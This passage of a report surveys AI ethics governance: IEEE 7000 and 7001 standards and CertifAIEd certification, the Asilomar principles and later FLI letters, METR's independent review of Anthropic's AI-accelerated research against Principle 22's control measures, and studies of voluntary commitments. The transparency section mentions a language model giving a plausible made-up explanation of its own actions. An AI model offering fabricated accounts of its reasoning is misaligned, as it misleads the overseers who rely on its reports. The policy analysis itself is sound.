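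The published case studies are encouraging but limited. Students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 ways its platform could harm people's values and 63 values it could promote. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the method uncovers ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. These are counts of what people wrote down, not of harms the finished products avoided. The method's timing also matters, because a case study of a telemedicine company found that managers were reluctant to change their plans once they had settled the product's business purpose.

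### IEEE 7001: different levels for different audiences

IEEE 7001 develops the idea in the 2016 draft that an owner, a certifier and an accident investigator need different information. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft standard, which they helped to write, in *IEEE P7001*. The draft standard has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5 for each of five audiences. Each level describes something an assessor can check is present or absent.

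For people who use a robot, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive guide or simulation. At level 3 the robot can explain what it has just done, and at level 4 it can answer questions about what it would do in other circumstances. The draft did not define a level 5 for this audience. A maker can skip one of these levels, for example by providing a simulation instead of a manual, but each level for investigators includes everything below it.

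A company planning a robot to help an older woman at home might choose these levels:

| Audience | Level | What the company provides |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 4 | Answers to questions such as "What would you do if I fell down?" |
| Visitors and the wider public | 2 | A robot that is recognisably a machine, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 3 | A description of the system, evidence of how the company tested it, and a simulation |
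| Accident investigators | 4 | A log of what the robot sensed, did and decided, with its reasons |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | An ethical risk assessment and full records of how the company manages quality and ethics |

Suppose the robot knocks the woman over at night. A level 1 recording shows that it drove into her. The level 2 log shows that its sensors had detected something in its path. The level 3 log also records its decision to continue to its charger. The level 4 log adds that it continued because it had classified her as a curtain, so the manufacturer knows which part to fix. Level 5 would add tools to help the investigator visualise the log.

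Winfield and colleagues set the upper levels beyond what most robots could do in 2021, to push designers to improve. A language model can now give a fluent answer to "Why did you do that?", but the draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of an action, so a plausible explanation that the system made up would not count.

To comply, a robot need only reach level 1 for a single audience, which its maker could achieve with a user manual. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to call a system "compliant" without giving its level for every audience. They recommend an ethical risk assessment to decide which levels are high enough. For a hospital cleaning robot that does not learn and has few behaviours, they think level 3 is enough for investigators.

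*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) objects more generally to relying on one standard for generative AI, arguing that it will probably serve the most powerful group, such as the developers, while creating the impression that everyone has what they need. The five scales of IEEE 7001 are a good answer in principle, but the low minimum lets a company serve one audience and ignore the other four.

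### The certification programme

IEEE also certifies products through its CertifAIEd programme. Assessors use the programme's own criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, so certification does not mean that a product meets IEEE 7001 or any other standard in the series.

The first test was on an email sorter at Wiener Stadtwerke, a company owned by the City of Vienna. Its energy business received more than 1,000 customer emails a day, and an employee had to assign each to one of about 15 categories before the company trained a system to do it. Dietmar Schabus, the data scientist who worked on the system, described the assessment in an article for IEEE.

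A panel of five experts rated how likely the sorter was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged that the risk was low and that accountability was the most relevant subject. The company then had to provide evidence on 43 criteria, including how it analysed errors and who had authority over the system. It submitted a 150-page file. The panel commented on each criterion and recommended certification, and IEEE announced the award in November 2021.

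Schabus called the framework excellent, and the experts' comments probably helped his company. But he was writing as a successful applicant about a system whose mistakes mostly sent an email to the wrong team. The test provides little evidence of how the programme would deal with a system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan.

The German inspection company TÜV SÜD issued its first CertifAIEd certificate to Digicust, an Austrian logistics start-up (TÜV SÜD, 2024). The assessment took about a year, according to PresseBox. Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0* reports that 167 people in 28 countries had qualified as assessors by November 2024. That number indicates interest in the training but not how many products the assessors have certified. In 2026, the programme's main page still quoted only one customer, the City of Vienna.

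IEEE also offers an "assessed" label, which requires only a basic review by one licensed assessor. IEEE says this review does not meet the requirements for certification, but customers may not notice the difference between the two labels.

### Who uses the standards

IEEE 7000 received its clearest recognition in 2022, when the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Many companies and governments look to these two bodies first for standards, so adoption made IEEE 7000 easier to find and to cite in a contract, though it does not show that anyone has followed the standard.

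ISO and IEC also published a competing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. According to CEPA, a think tank, it requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and respond to problems. Private auditors certify companies against it. It covers how a company is managed, whereas IEEE 7000 and 7001 cover the design of a particular system, so a company could use all three. But a company that wants only one certificate to show customers may well choose the one from ISO and IEC.

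The EU's AI Act gives companies little reason to choose IEEE's documents. A company can gain a legal presumption that it complies with the Act by following harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. IEEE is not one of those bodies. In 2024 it helped publish a joint specification for assessing whether AI is trustworthy, which it presented as a resource for implementing the Act. The specification may help a company prepare, but following it does not give the company that presumption.

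Public purchasing could matter more. In 2025 IEEE published standard 3119, on how public agencies should buy AI, but there is no good evidence yet that any government generally requires suppliers to follow the 7000 series.

Researchers have used the standards in experiments. For example, *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a study whose designers followed IEEE 7001 when they gave a robot clearer explanations, gestures and signs. There are no reliable figures on how many companies use the standards. There are also no independent comparisons of similar products built with and without them, so nobody can say how much the standards improve products.

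### Criticisms and replies

The most practical objection is the time and money required. A small company may not have a year to spend on certification or the staff to compile a 150-page file. An individual who is not an IEEE member pays $649 for the professional certificate and exam, and the optional self-study course costs another $799. IEEE's *Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (AIS)* advertises free access to its standards on AI ethics and governance, but this saves little compared with the cost of following them.

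Spiekermann and Winkler accept that their method is expensive, especially for existing products, which may need a new architecture. A company may also have to replace suppliers that refuse to open their systems to inspection. They reply that teams using the method think of more product ideas and find more harms. The chief technology officer of UNICEF's Yoma platform told them that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again.

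The initiative also depends on volunteers, and open membership does not guarantee that enough of them will stay to finish a draft. IEEE has kept starting new projects while older ones wait, and its project numbers had reached P7030 by July 2026.

Nine of the P7001 paper's 13 authors worked at universities and none worked at a leading AI developer. This suggests that industry did not dominate the working group, although the group may have had other members. Critics of technical standards often worry about such dominance, because companies can pay employees to attend meetings and most charities cannot. Limited industry involvement made it less likely that large companies would weaken the text, but it also gave them less stake in using it.

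The most serious criticism of IEEE 7000 is that a team can fill in a Value Register perfectly and still build a harmful product, because the standard leaves the ranking of values largely to the company's leaders and the people they invite. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020) acknowledged in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* how difficult it is to measure whether a system is ethical. Their best defence is that a written record lets an organisation trace who made a choice and why, though this helps outsiders only if the company shows them the record.

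Winfield and colleagues replied similarly to the objection that engineers cannot yet meet the higher levels of IEEE 7001 for systems that learn. They argued that an honest assessment is useful even when it shows a system to be opaque, because a buyer then knows what is missing. This is persuasive when an independent assessor publishes the result, but the standard is voluntary and a company can keep a poor score private.

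### The initiative in 2025 and 2026

IEEE relaunched the programme as Global Initiative 2.0 and renewed it in 2026. According to IEEE, its plans include exploring standards for generative AI, practical toolkits for particular industries, and a report on why developers should build in safety from the start instead of mainly managing risks afterwards. The planned report revives the 2016 superintelligence chapter's call for systems that are "safe by design". The initiative also plans a campaign to "revitalise" the 7000 series and make it better known, which suggests that its leaders think too few people use the standards.

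New projects address technology that hardly existed when the initiative began. P7018 covers security in generative models, and P7022 covers the evaluation of generative AI and AI agents in business software. If they take as long as the transparency and fail-safe standards did, IEEE will publish them five to seven years after authorising them, when the systems may be very different. Winfield and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by writing requirements that do not depend on a particular technology and suggesting that other groups add detailed versions for fields such as healthcare and self-driving cars.

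## What became of the Asilomar principles

FLI had no standards procedure like IEEE's and no member companies to carry out its advice. After the conference it put the 23 principles online and invited people to sign them.

### Signatures and a resolution in California

Hundreds of people had signed the Asilomar principles by the end of January 2017, according to Cosmic Log's *Should we hook up AI to our brains?* (2017). The Future of Life Institute now counts 5,720 signatures. In 2023, when the total was nearly as high, almost 1,800 signers were AI researchers.

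The Future of Life Institute wrote in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that research leaders at Google DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI had endorsed the principles. Its named signers included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jeff Dean of Google, Tom Gruber of Apple, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They signed as individuals, so their signatures did not commit their employers.

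California is the only state whose legislature endorsed the principles. Kevin Kiley, a state assemblyman, thought legislators had looked at AI too narrowly, and told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area" (Techwire's *Kiley: How Should the State Handle AI Legislation?*). He introduced a resolution to endorse the principles in April 2018. The resolution gained 73 sponsors (Plural Policy's *ACR 215*, 2018). The Assembly passed it in June, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 30 August.

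The California Legislature's resolution, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), is mostly a copy of the principles. In it, the Legislature "expresses its support" for them as guiding values for developing AI and for related public policy. Its only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. A concurrent resolution of this kind states an opinion and does not create law. FLI called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles set no enforceable rules.

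Another Assembly member, Josh Hoover, tried to renew the resolution in 2023. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) recorded no supporters or opponents, although AI companies would normally take a position on a measure that affected their business. The committee's analyst wrote that the resolution did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, apparently overlooking the words "existential risks" in Principle 21. The Assembly voted 74 to 0 for the resolution, which then went to a Senate committee. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows no further action.

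California adopted binding rules on AI companies' safety protocols in 2025, seven years after Kiley's resolution. Senate Bill 53 requires companies to be open about those protocols, protects whistle-blowers and sets up a way to report serious incidents, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*.

### Four principles and the record since 2017

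Under Principle 2, investment in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use. People were already paying for such research in 2017, and FLI still offers fellowships to doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. But the principle sets no amount, so an investor who put a billion dollars into AI and a thousand dollars into safety research would satisfy it. Hassabis, who signed it, said on 4 December 2026 that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). If he is right, current spending is about a tenth of what it should be, but the principle is too vague for anyone to call that a breach.

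Under Principle 5, teams should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thinks they have not done so. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race", and in December 2025 it said that AI companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments. FLI was campaigning for regulation by then, so it was not a neutral judge. But in September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called on the industry to slow down, which he would have had little reason to do if the companies had already agreed on a safe pace. The companies have probably broken this principle, although outsiders cannot tell how many corners each has cut.

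Principle 18, on avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, may have failed before the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published it. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales who signed the list, told FLI that the race was "happening amongst militaries around the world already, today". He expected armies to field crude systems that could not tell soldiers from civilians. In September 2026, at a forum in New York that FLI co-sponsored, ministers and United Nations officials were still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty. The lack of a treaty does not prove that there is a race, and the principle does not define one. Still, states have probably broken the principle, which they never agreed to and which its signatories had no power to enforce.

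### Systems that improve themselves

Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The problem was hypothetical in 2017. By 2026 AI companies were using their models to help build better ones, and Anthropic let outsiders examine the results.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks on the work. Its staff reviewed employee surveys and data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

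Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, so a year's gains might take anywhere from about eleven months to about four. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

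Principle 22 arose from concern about AI that makes better AI, which then makes still better AI. A company whose models help build their successors has started a loop of that kind, even if people control each step. Anthropic could fairly argue that the principle's wording does not cover its work, because people still direct the research and no single system is "designed to recursively self-improve".

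Anthropic's control measures include published risk reports and an early-warning threshold, in its safety policy, for research that AI has accelerated. METR has been able to criticise both. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and that the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July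 was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he gave AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern.

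An outside group was therefore able to dispute a company's account of its own research, and the company soon took a more cautious position. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold and decided when it had been met. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers can see that controls exist but not whether they are strict. Principle 22 is too vague to tell whether Anthropic has kept it, and METR's assessment did not cover how other companies control their research.

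### From principles to a prohibition

In its open letter of March 2023, FLI quoted Principle 20, that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and added that "this level of planning and management is not happening".

This time FLI asked for something anyone could check. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every key developer. Governments should impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols that outsiders would audit. The companies kept training, and later models were much more powerful than the original GPT-4.

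In FLI's next major statement, on 22 October 2025, signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. The statement contained no requests to companies, and only governments could enforce the prohibition.

Stuart Russell, who had helped to organise Asilomar, argued that the proposed prohibition was not a ban in the usual sense but a requirement for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say could cause human extinction (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The prohibition does have conditions, but "broad scientific consensus" is no easier to measure than "commensurate" was, and somebody would have to decide when scientists had reached it. The condition about public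 support also goes beyond safety, since a system that every expert considered safe would remain illegal if most people did not want it.

FLI had begun to rely on public opinion as well as experts. Along with the statement, it published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got that number by subtracting the 5% who supported unregulated development, which would count everyone who gave any other answer as not wanting a race.

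In March 2026 a coalition that included FLI issued *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The coalition's members wrote it at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Some of its 33 principles are Asilomar principles with stronger terms.

| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | People should choose how and whether to delegate decisions (16) | Nearly the same words, plus off-switches for powerful systems |
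| Harm | It should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm (7) | Nearly the same words, plus who is responsible |
| Prosperity | Broad sharing of the wealth AI creates (15) | Nearly the same words |
| Self-improvement | Strict safety and control measures (22) | No systems that can improve themselves autonomously or copy themselves |
| Superintelligence | Only for the benefit of all humanity (23) | Prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support |
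| Oversight | No inspectors or penalties | Independent oversight, "not industry self-regulation"; legal liability, and criminal penalties for some executives |

According to Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, FLI also started an advertising campaign in five US states with a budget of up to $8 million. The campaign tried to persuade voters in states including Iowa and Kentucky, whereas at Asilomar nine years earlier FLI had sought agreement among invited experts.

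### Who signed in 2017 and who signed later

Bengio and Russell signed all four texts, but few of the people who ran leading laboratories did. The heads of smaller AI companies, such as Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, signed the 2023 letter along with Musk (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic did not.

Two months later those three chief executives did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority but did not call for any specific action. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that Yann LeCun of Meta did not sign it. The heads of the leading laboratories were willing to warn publicly that AI might cause human extinction, but not to support a six-month pause. They may have been acting out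 of self-interest, or they may each have believed that a pause would help less careful competitors.

As the laboratory leaders stopped signing, many other people signed. The 2023 letter has 31,810 signatures and the 2025 statement has 134,015. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the 2025 statement, though their employers' chief executives did not. Other signers included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The 2026 declaration added the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several Christian organisations. These supporters can put pressure on legislators but cannot change how a laboratory trains its models.

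### What the biologists had in 1975

The molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had already stopped some of their own work. The year before, a group led by Paul Berg had publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, including some that members of the group had been planning. Most people who signed FLI's 2023 letter, by contrast, were asking others to stop work.

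The biologists also agreed on rules that a laboratory could follow, which matched types of experiment to levels of containment. A riskier experiment needed a more secure laboratory, and often a weakened strain of bacteria that could not survive outside it. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, turned these rules into detailed guidelines, and a university that ignored them could lose its grants.

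The 2017 meeting had no pause, no specific rules and no funder with that kind of power. FLI's own grants were far too small to influence Google or Facebook, which paid for their own research. The profession was also less united. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes an interview in which Patrick Lin called the exercise "standard-setting" in a field with "no cohesive identity".

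Even a close copy of the 1975 arrangement would have had limited effect on AI. The NIH guidelines did not bind privately funded companies, though many biotechnology firms chose to follow them. Similar rules on public grants in 2017 would have covered university researchers but not DeepMind. A government that wanted to control the leading AI developers would have needed a law, which FLI eventually asked for. In a footnote to its 2023 letter, FLI listed human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics as examples of technologies that society had paused, but did not include recombinant DNA.

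### Whether the agreement mattered

On its page about the conference, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes the principles as "formative to many subsequent AI ethics and governance efforts." There is some support for this. The principles gave people who wanted stronger rules phrases that prominent researchers had already accepted. They also let FLI argue in 2023 that laboratory leaders had promised careful planning and were not doing it, which is more persuasive than accusing them of breaking a rule they had never accepted.

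But FLI was usually quoting itself. It organised the 2017 conference, published the 2023 letter and belonged to the coalition behind the 2026 declaration, so the repeated wording is weak evidence of wider influence. California's resolution is better evidence because legislators chose to adopt the text, although they gave up nothing by doing so. The name has also spread. In April 2026 more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security, and the organisers published a new set of "Asilomar Principles" (Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*).

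The sceptical view is that people with opposing interests could agree in 2017 only because the agreement committed them to nothing. Hibbard warned within weeks of the conference that the public would have to trust "technology elites" to follow the principles and to interpret their ambiguities reasonably. Later events largely support him. Leading laboratory heads signed the principles but did not sign FLI's later call for a pause.

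Defenders of the principles can answer that the stakes had changed by 2023, when a pause would have affected valuable products in a fierce competition. Someone who signed in 2017 may have been sincere and later faced a harder choice. That is plausible, but safety rules are most useful when following them requires sacrifice. The sceptical view better explains why the laboratory leaders signed. The principles' later influence came mainly from how FLI used those leaders' signatures.

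Laboratories are still willing to take part in such exercises. On 4 December 2026, representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia joined King Charles III in London as the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles for responsible AI. The participants had developed them in confidential discussions since September. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and people must always remain in control of it. Hassabis called them an "important initiative", and the king hoped for their "more rapid and practical implementation".

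## Whether voluntary principles changed what companies do

Researchers began to disagree about the value of voluntary AI principles soon after the first ones appeared. Some think principles without penalties change little and give governments a reason to put off making laws. Others think they prepare the way for standards and laws, even if companies do not change much at first.

### The case against principles without penalties

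AI4People found that most AI principles fitted the four principles of medical ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, argued that those four principles work in medicine because of institutions that AI development lacks. Doctors share their patients' aim of better health and owe them a legal duty of care. The profession has a long history of working out what good conduct involves, and it has tested ways of applying those standards, such as consent procedures and ethics committees. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence.

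An engineer who builds a biased hiring tool owes most of her duties to her employer, not to the job applicants, and she doesn't need a licence that someone could take away. If her company has promised fairness, its managers decide what that promise requires whenever it conflicts with a deadline.

Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) argues that companies and governments could present ethics as an easier alternative to regulation, and could choose whichever list of principles suited them. It proposes several tests of a serious commitment, including outside participation, independent oversight, and a clear account of how the commitment relates to existing law. The Partnership on AI meets the test of outside participation through its nonprofit partners and independent directors, but fails the test of independent oversight because no outsider checks whether members keep the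 tenets.

Principles could delay a law if companies responded to a proposed rule by saying they had just made commitments on the same subject. Waiting to see whether the commitments work sounds reasonable, but unless someone checks them, nobody can show that they have failed, and the waiting can go on for years.

### The case for them

Supporters can accept that principles do little by themselves and still argue that they supply common terms. In 2016 legislators, engineers and campaigners often lacked such terms for what they wanted from AI. Once they all talk about transparency, a committee can define levels of it, a company can build to one, and a legislature can require it. IEEE's work on explaining robots' decisions went from the shared term to defined levels, although there is little evidence that companies use the resulting standard.

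Principles can also build expertise. A company that promises to review its AI systems has to employ people who can do the reviews. They learn which tests find real faults and which waste time, and some later work for standards bodies or governments. Laws may improve as a result, and companies may resist them less because they already do much of what the laws require. California's 2025 law, for example, requires AI companies to disclose safety protocols of a kind that leading laboratories had already begun to publish voluntarily.

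Supporters and critics of voluntary principles agree on more than it seems. When the digital-rights group Access Now joined the Partnership in 2019, it wrote that ethical principles "can only be a first step" and that binding safeguards had to follow. The two sides disagree about whether voluntary principles speed up or delay those safeguards.

### An experiment with software developers

If principles work by guiding the people who build systems, developers who have just read a code of ethics should sometimes make different decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, using the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing professionals.

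The researchers recruited 63 students from a software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as its lead developer. They told about half the participants, chosen at random, only that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them access to the full text.

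All the participants then considered 11 situations, most adapted from dilemmas that developers had described online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One situation resembled a dispute in which an engineer took self-driving car software home from Waymo and then went to work for Uber. Participants could download data onto a personal hard drive to continue working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics chose to take the data home, compared with six of the 56 who had not, or about one in ten in each group.

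McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they retested only the data from students who had opened the code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page.

The experiment is good evidence against a large effect but cannot rule out a modest one. With about 50 professionals in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that message. In other fields, several earlier studies found that people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, while others found no effect.

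A questionnaire also leaves out the pressures of a real job. A developer who refuses an order may lose a promotion, which probably makes a code of ethics less effective at work than in a questionnaire. But a code can also give her something to cite when she refuses, an effect the experiment could not measure because it involved no managers.

News stories may have had more influence than the code of ethics. One situation in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars cut their emissions only when they detected an official test. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal said they would write test-evading software, while the other students were more willing to do so. The study did not randomize who knew about the scandal, so these 19 may have differed from the others in other ways. If the effect is real, records of past failures such as the AI Incident Database could influence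 developers more than the Partnership's tenets do.

### Access Now's year in the Partnership

Any influence the Partnership has on its members would mostly happen in meetings closed to outsiders. Access Now took part in those meetings for about a year. It joined hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", and resigned in October 2020.

In its resignation letter, Access Now thanked the Partnership for a good learning experience, but complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in it. Access Now said it had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted governments to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that allow mass surveillance, and recognised that the Partnership would never take that position.

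These complaints do not carry equal weight. A group that campaigns for a ban was always likely to be disappointed by an organisation whose members included sellers of the technology. Its observation that companies' attitudes had not changed is more useful, because it had joined hoping they would and could observe them as a member. But a year is a short time to judge this, and companies can change their products without telling the group.

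Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, gave roughly that answer to VentureBeat. She said the organisation had been running programmes for only two years and would need more time to "meaningfully move the needle". As signs of progress, she cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in the competition to detect fake videos. She also said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced how companies dealt with the problem internally, but would not name the companies.

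Readers cannot verify that an unnamed company privately changed its mind, and a company can enter a competition without changing its own products. Later events gave Lyons some support. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted the Partnership's recommendations on data workers, and several companies then described how they had applied its framework for synthetic media.

In June 2020, during very large protests over racial justice in the United States, Amazon and Microsoft announced that they would temporarily stop selling facial recognition technology to police. The Partnership had published an educational guide to the technology but had taken no position on its use. Lyons said that the organisation decided case by case where it could have the most effect. The companies acted without needing the Partnership's advice, and the timing suggests that public pressure influenced them much more than the Partnership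 did.

### Promises that outsiders could score

In 2023, the White House obtained a larger set of promises from 15 AI companies, which made eight voluntary commitments. Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. They included testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting the models' limits, and protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that would let a thief run a copy of the model.

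In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. For example, they split the commitment to research social risks into four questions: whether the company had empowered its trust and safety teams, advanced safety research, taken steps to advance privacy, and taken steps to protect children. A company scored a point for each "yes" supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024.

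The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it, including Meta, Nvidia and IBM.

Membership of the Partnership had not brought its founding companies to a common level. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft each scored at least 60% and were among the top six, while Apple came last after nearly eight years as a member. Apple's score may be unfairly low, because it had signed the White House commitments only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

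The other two companies in the top six were OpenAI and Anthropic. All six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced models. Perhaps the forum helped its members keep their promises, but they also had the most powerful models and some of the largest safety teams, so they would probably have published more anyway.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not require public evidence, and a company might sensibly choose not to disclose how it protects its weights. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had few weights to protect. The 17% score therefore does not mean that the companies had left their weights unprotected.

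A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies' behaviour before and after they signed, so the 53% measures visible compliance rather than improvement. One of their search methods looked for actions since the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could score a point for something it was already doing. The researchers recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify what they had done differently.

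In 2026 the Partnership examined the narrower question of how well companies document the effects of their models after release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, according to Smith (2026) in *Report on foundation model impacts released*. They studied 13 model providers, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which are partners. They looked at four practices, which they divided into 19 activities: sharing information about how people use the models, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and violations of company policy, and sharing users' feedback.

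Several leading providers were working out what to publish and how, but the rest were slow. The public knew more than ever about how people used the models and how the models might affect jobs, but not how often the models caused harm or serious incidents. This gap is to be expected when companies choose what to disclose, because publishing usage figures carries little risk, while publishing a count of serious incidents could attract lawsuits and bad press.

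The Partnership examined both partners and non-partners, which came close to the public checking that its tenets lack. But it checked what companies had published about their models and mostly did not examine their conduct.

### What happened in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry provides a longer test with better data. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main US trade association for chemical makers started Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management practices on health, safety and the environment. Every member had to take part, but for many years the programme required no outside checks and had no real penalties for companies that did badly.

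The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). US law required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox used those reports to compare chemical companies inside and outside the programme from 1987 to 1996, taking account of how toxic the chemicals were and what kind of factory had released them. They found no sign that members improved faster than other companies, and if anything, members improved more slowly.

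This could happen if a company with a poor record joins to benefit from the reputation of cleaner members. If outsiders cannot tell them apart, the cleaner companies also gain less from further effort. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty governing itself without explicit sanctions.

Membership in Responsible Care was not random, so members may have had problems that would have slowed them down anyway. AI also differs from chemicals because a software company can often change a product in a week, while a factory may need new equipment. But Responsible Care resembled the Partnership in the ways that matter most here. Competitors with a shared reputation set it up in response to public fear, and its early version had no effective way to punish anyone.

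King and Lenox could test the programme only because the law required every factory to publish comparable figures, whether or not its owner had joined. No such figures exist for the harm that AI systems cause. If companies had to report serious incidents in a standard form, researchers could compare the Partnership's members with other companies in the same way.

Some voluntary agreements work well without penalties. According to John Markoff's 2016 New York Times article, technology companies agreed in the 1990s on a standard way to encrypt online purchases, which helped internet business grow for two decades. A company that ignored the standard would have had trouble doing business with everyone else. Many ethical commitments have the opposite incentives. If one company delays a model for safety tests and its rivals do not, the rivals gain customers. Voluntary agreement is therefore more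 likely to work for file formats or incident definitions than for promises to slow down.

### Traces in later guidelines and laws

Even if the principles did little to change companies' conduct directly, they could have influenced later rules. In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena collected 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, about 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Transparency was the most common subject, mentioned in 73 documents, followed by justice and fairness in 68.

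The three texts of 2016 and 2017 were therefore early examples of a kind of document that soon became very common. They may have prompted other organisations to write guidelines, but the same public worries and technical advances could have led those organisations to do so independently. Jobin and her colleagues also found that documents using the same word disagreed about what it meant, why it mattered and who had to act on it.

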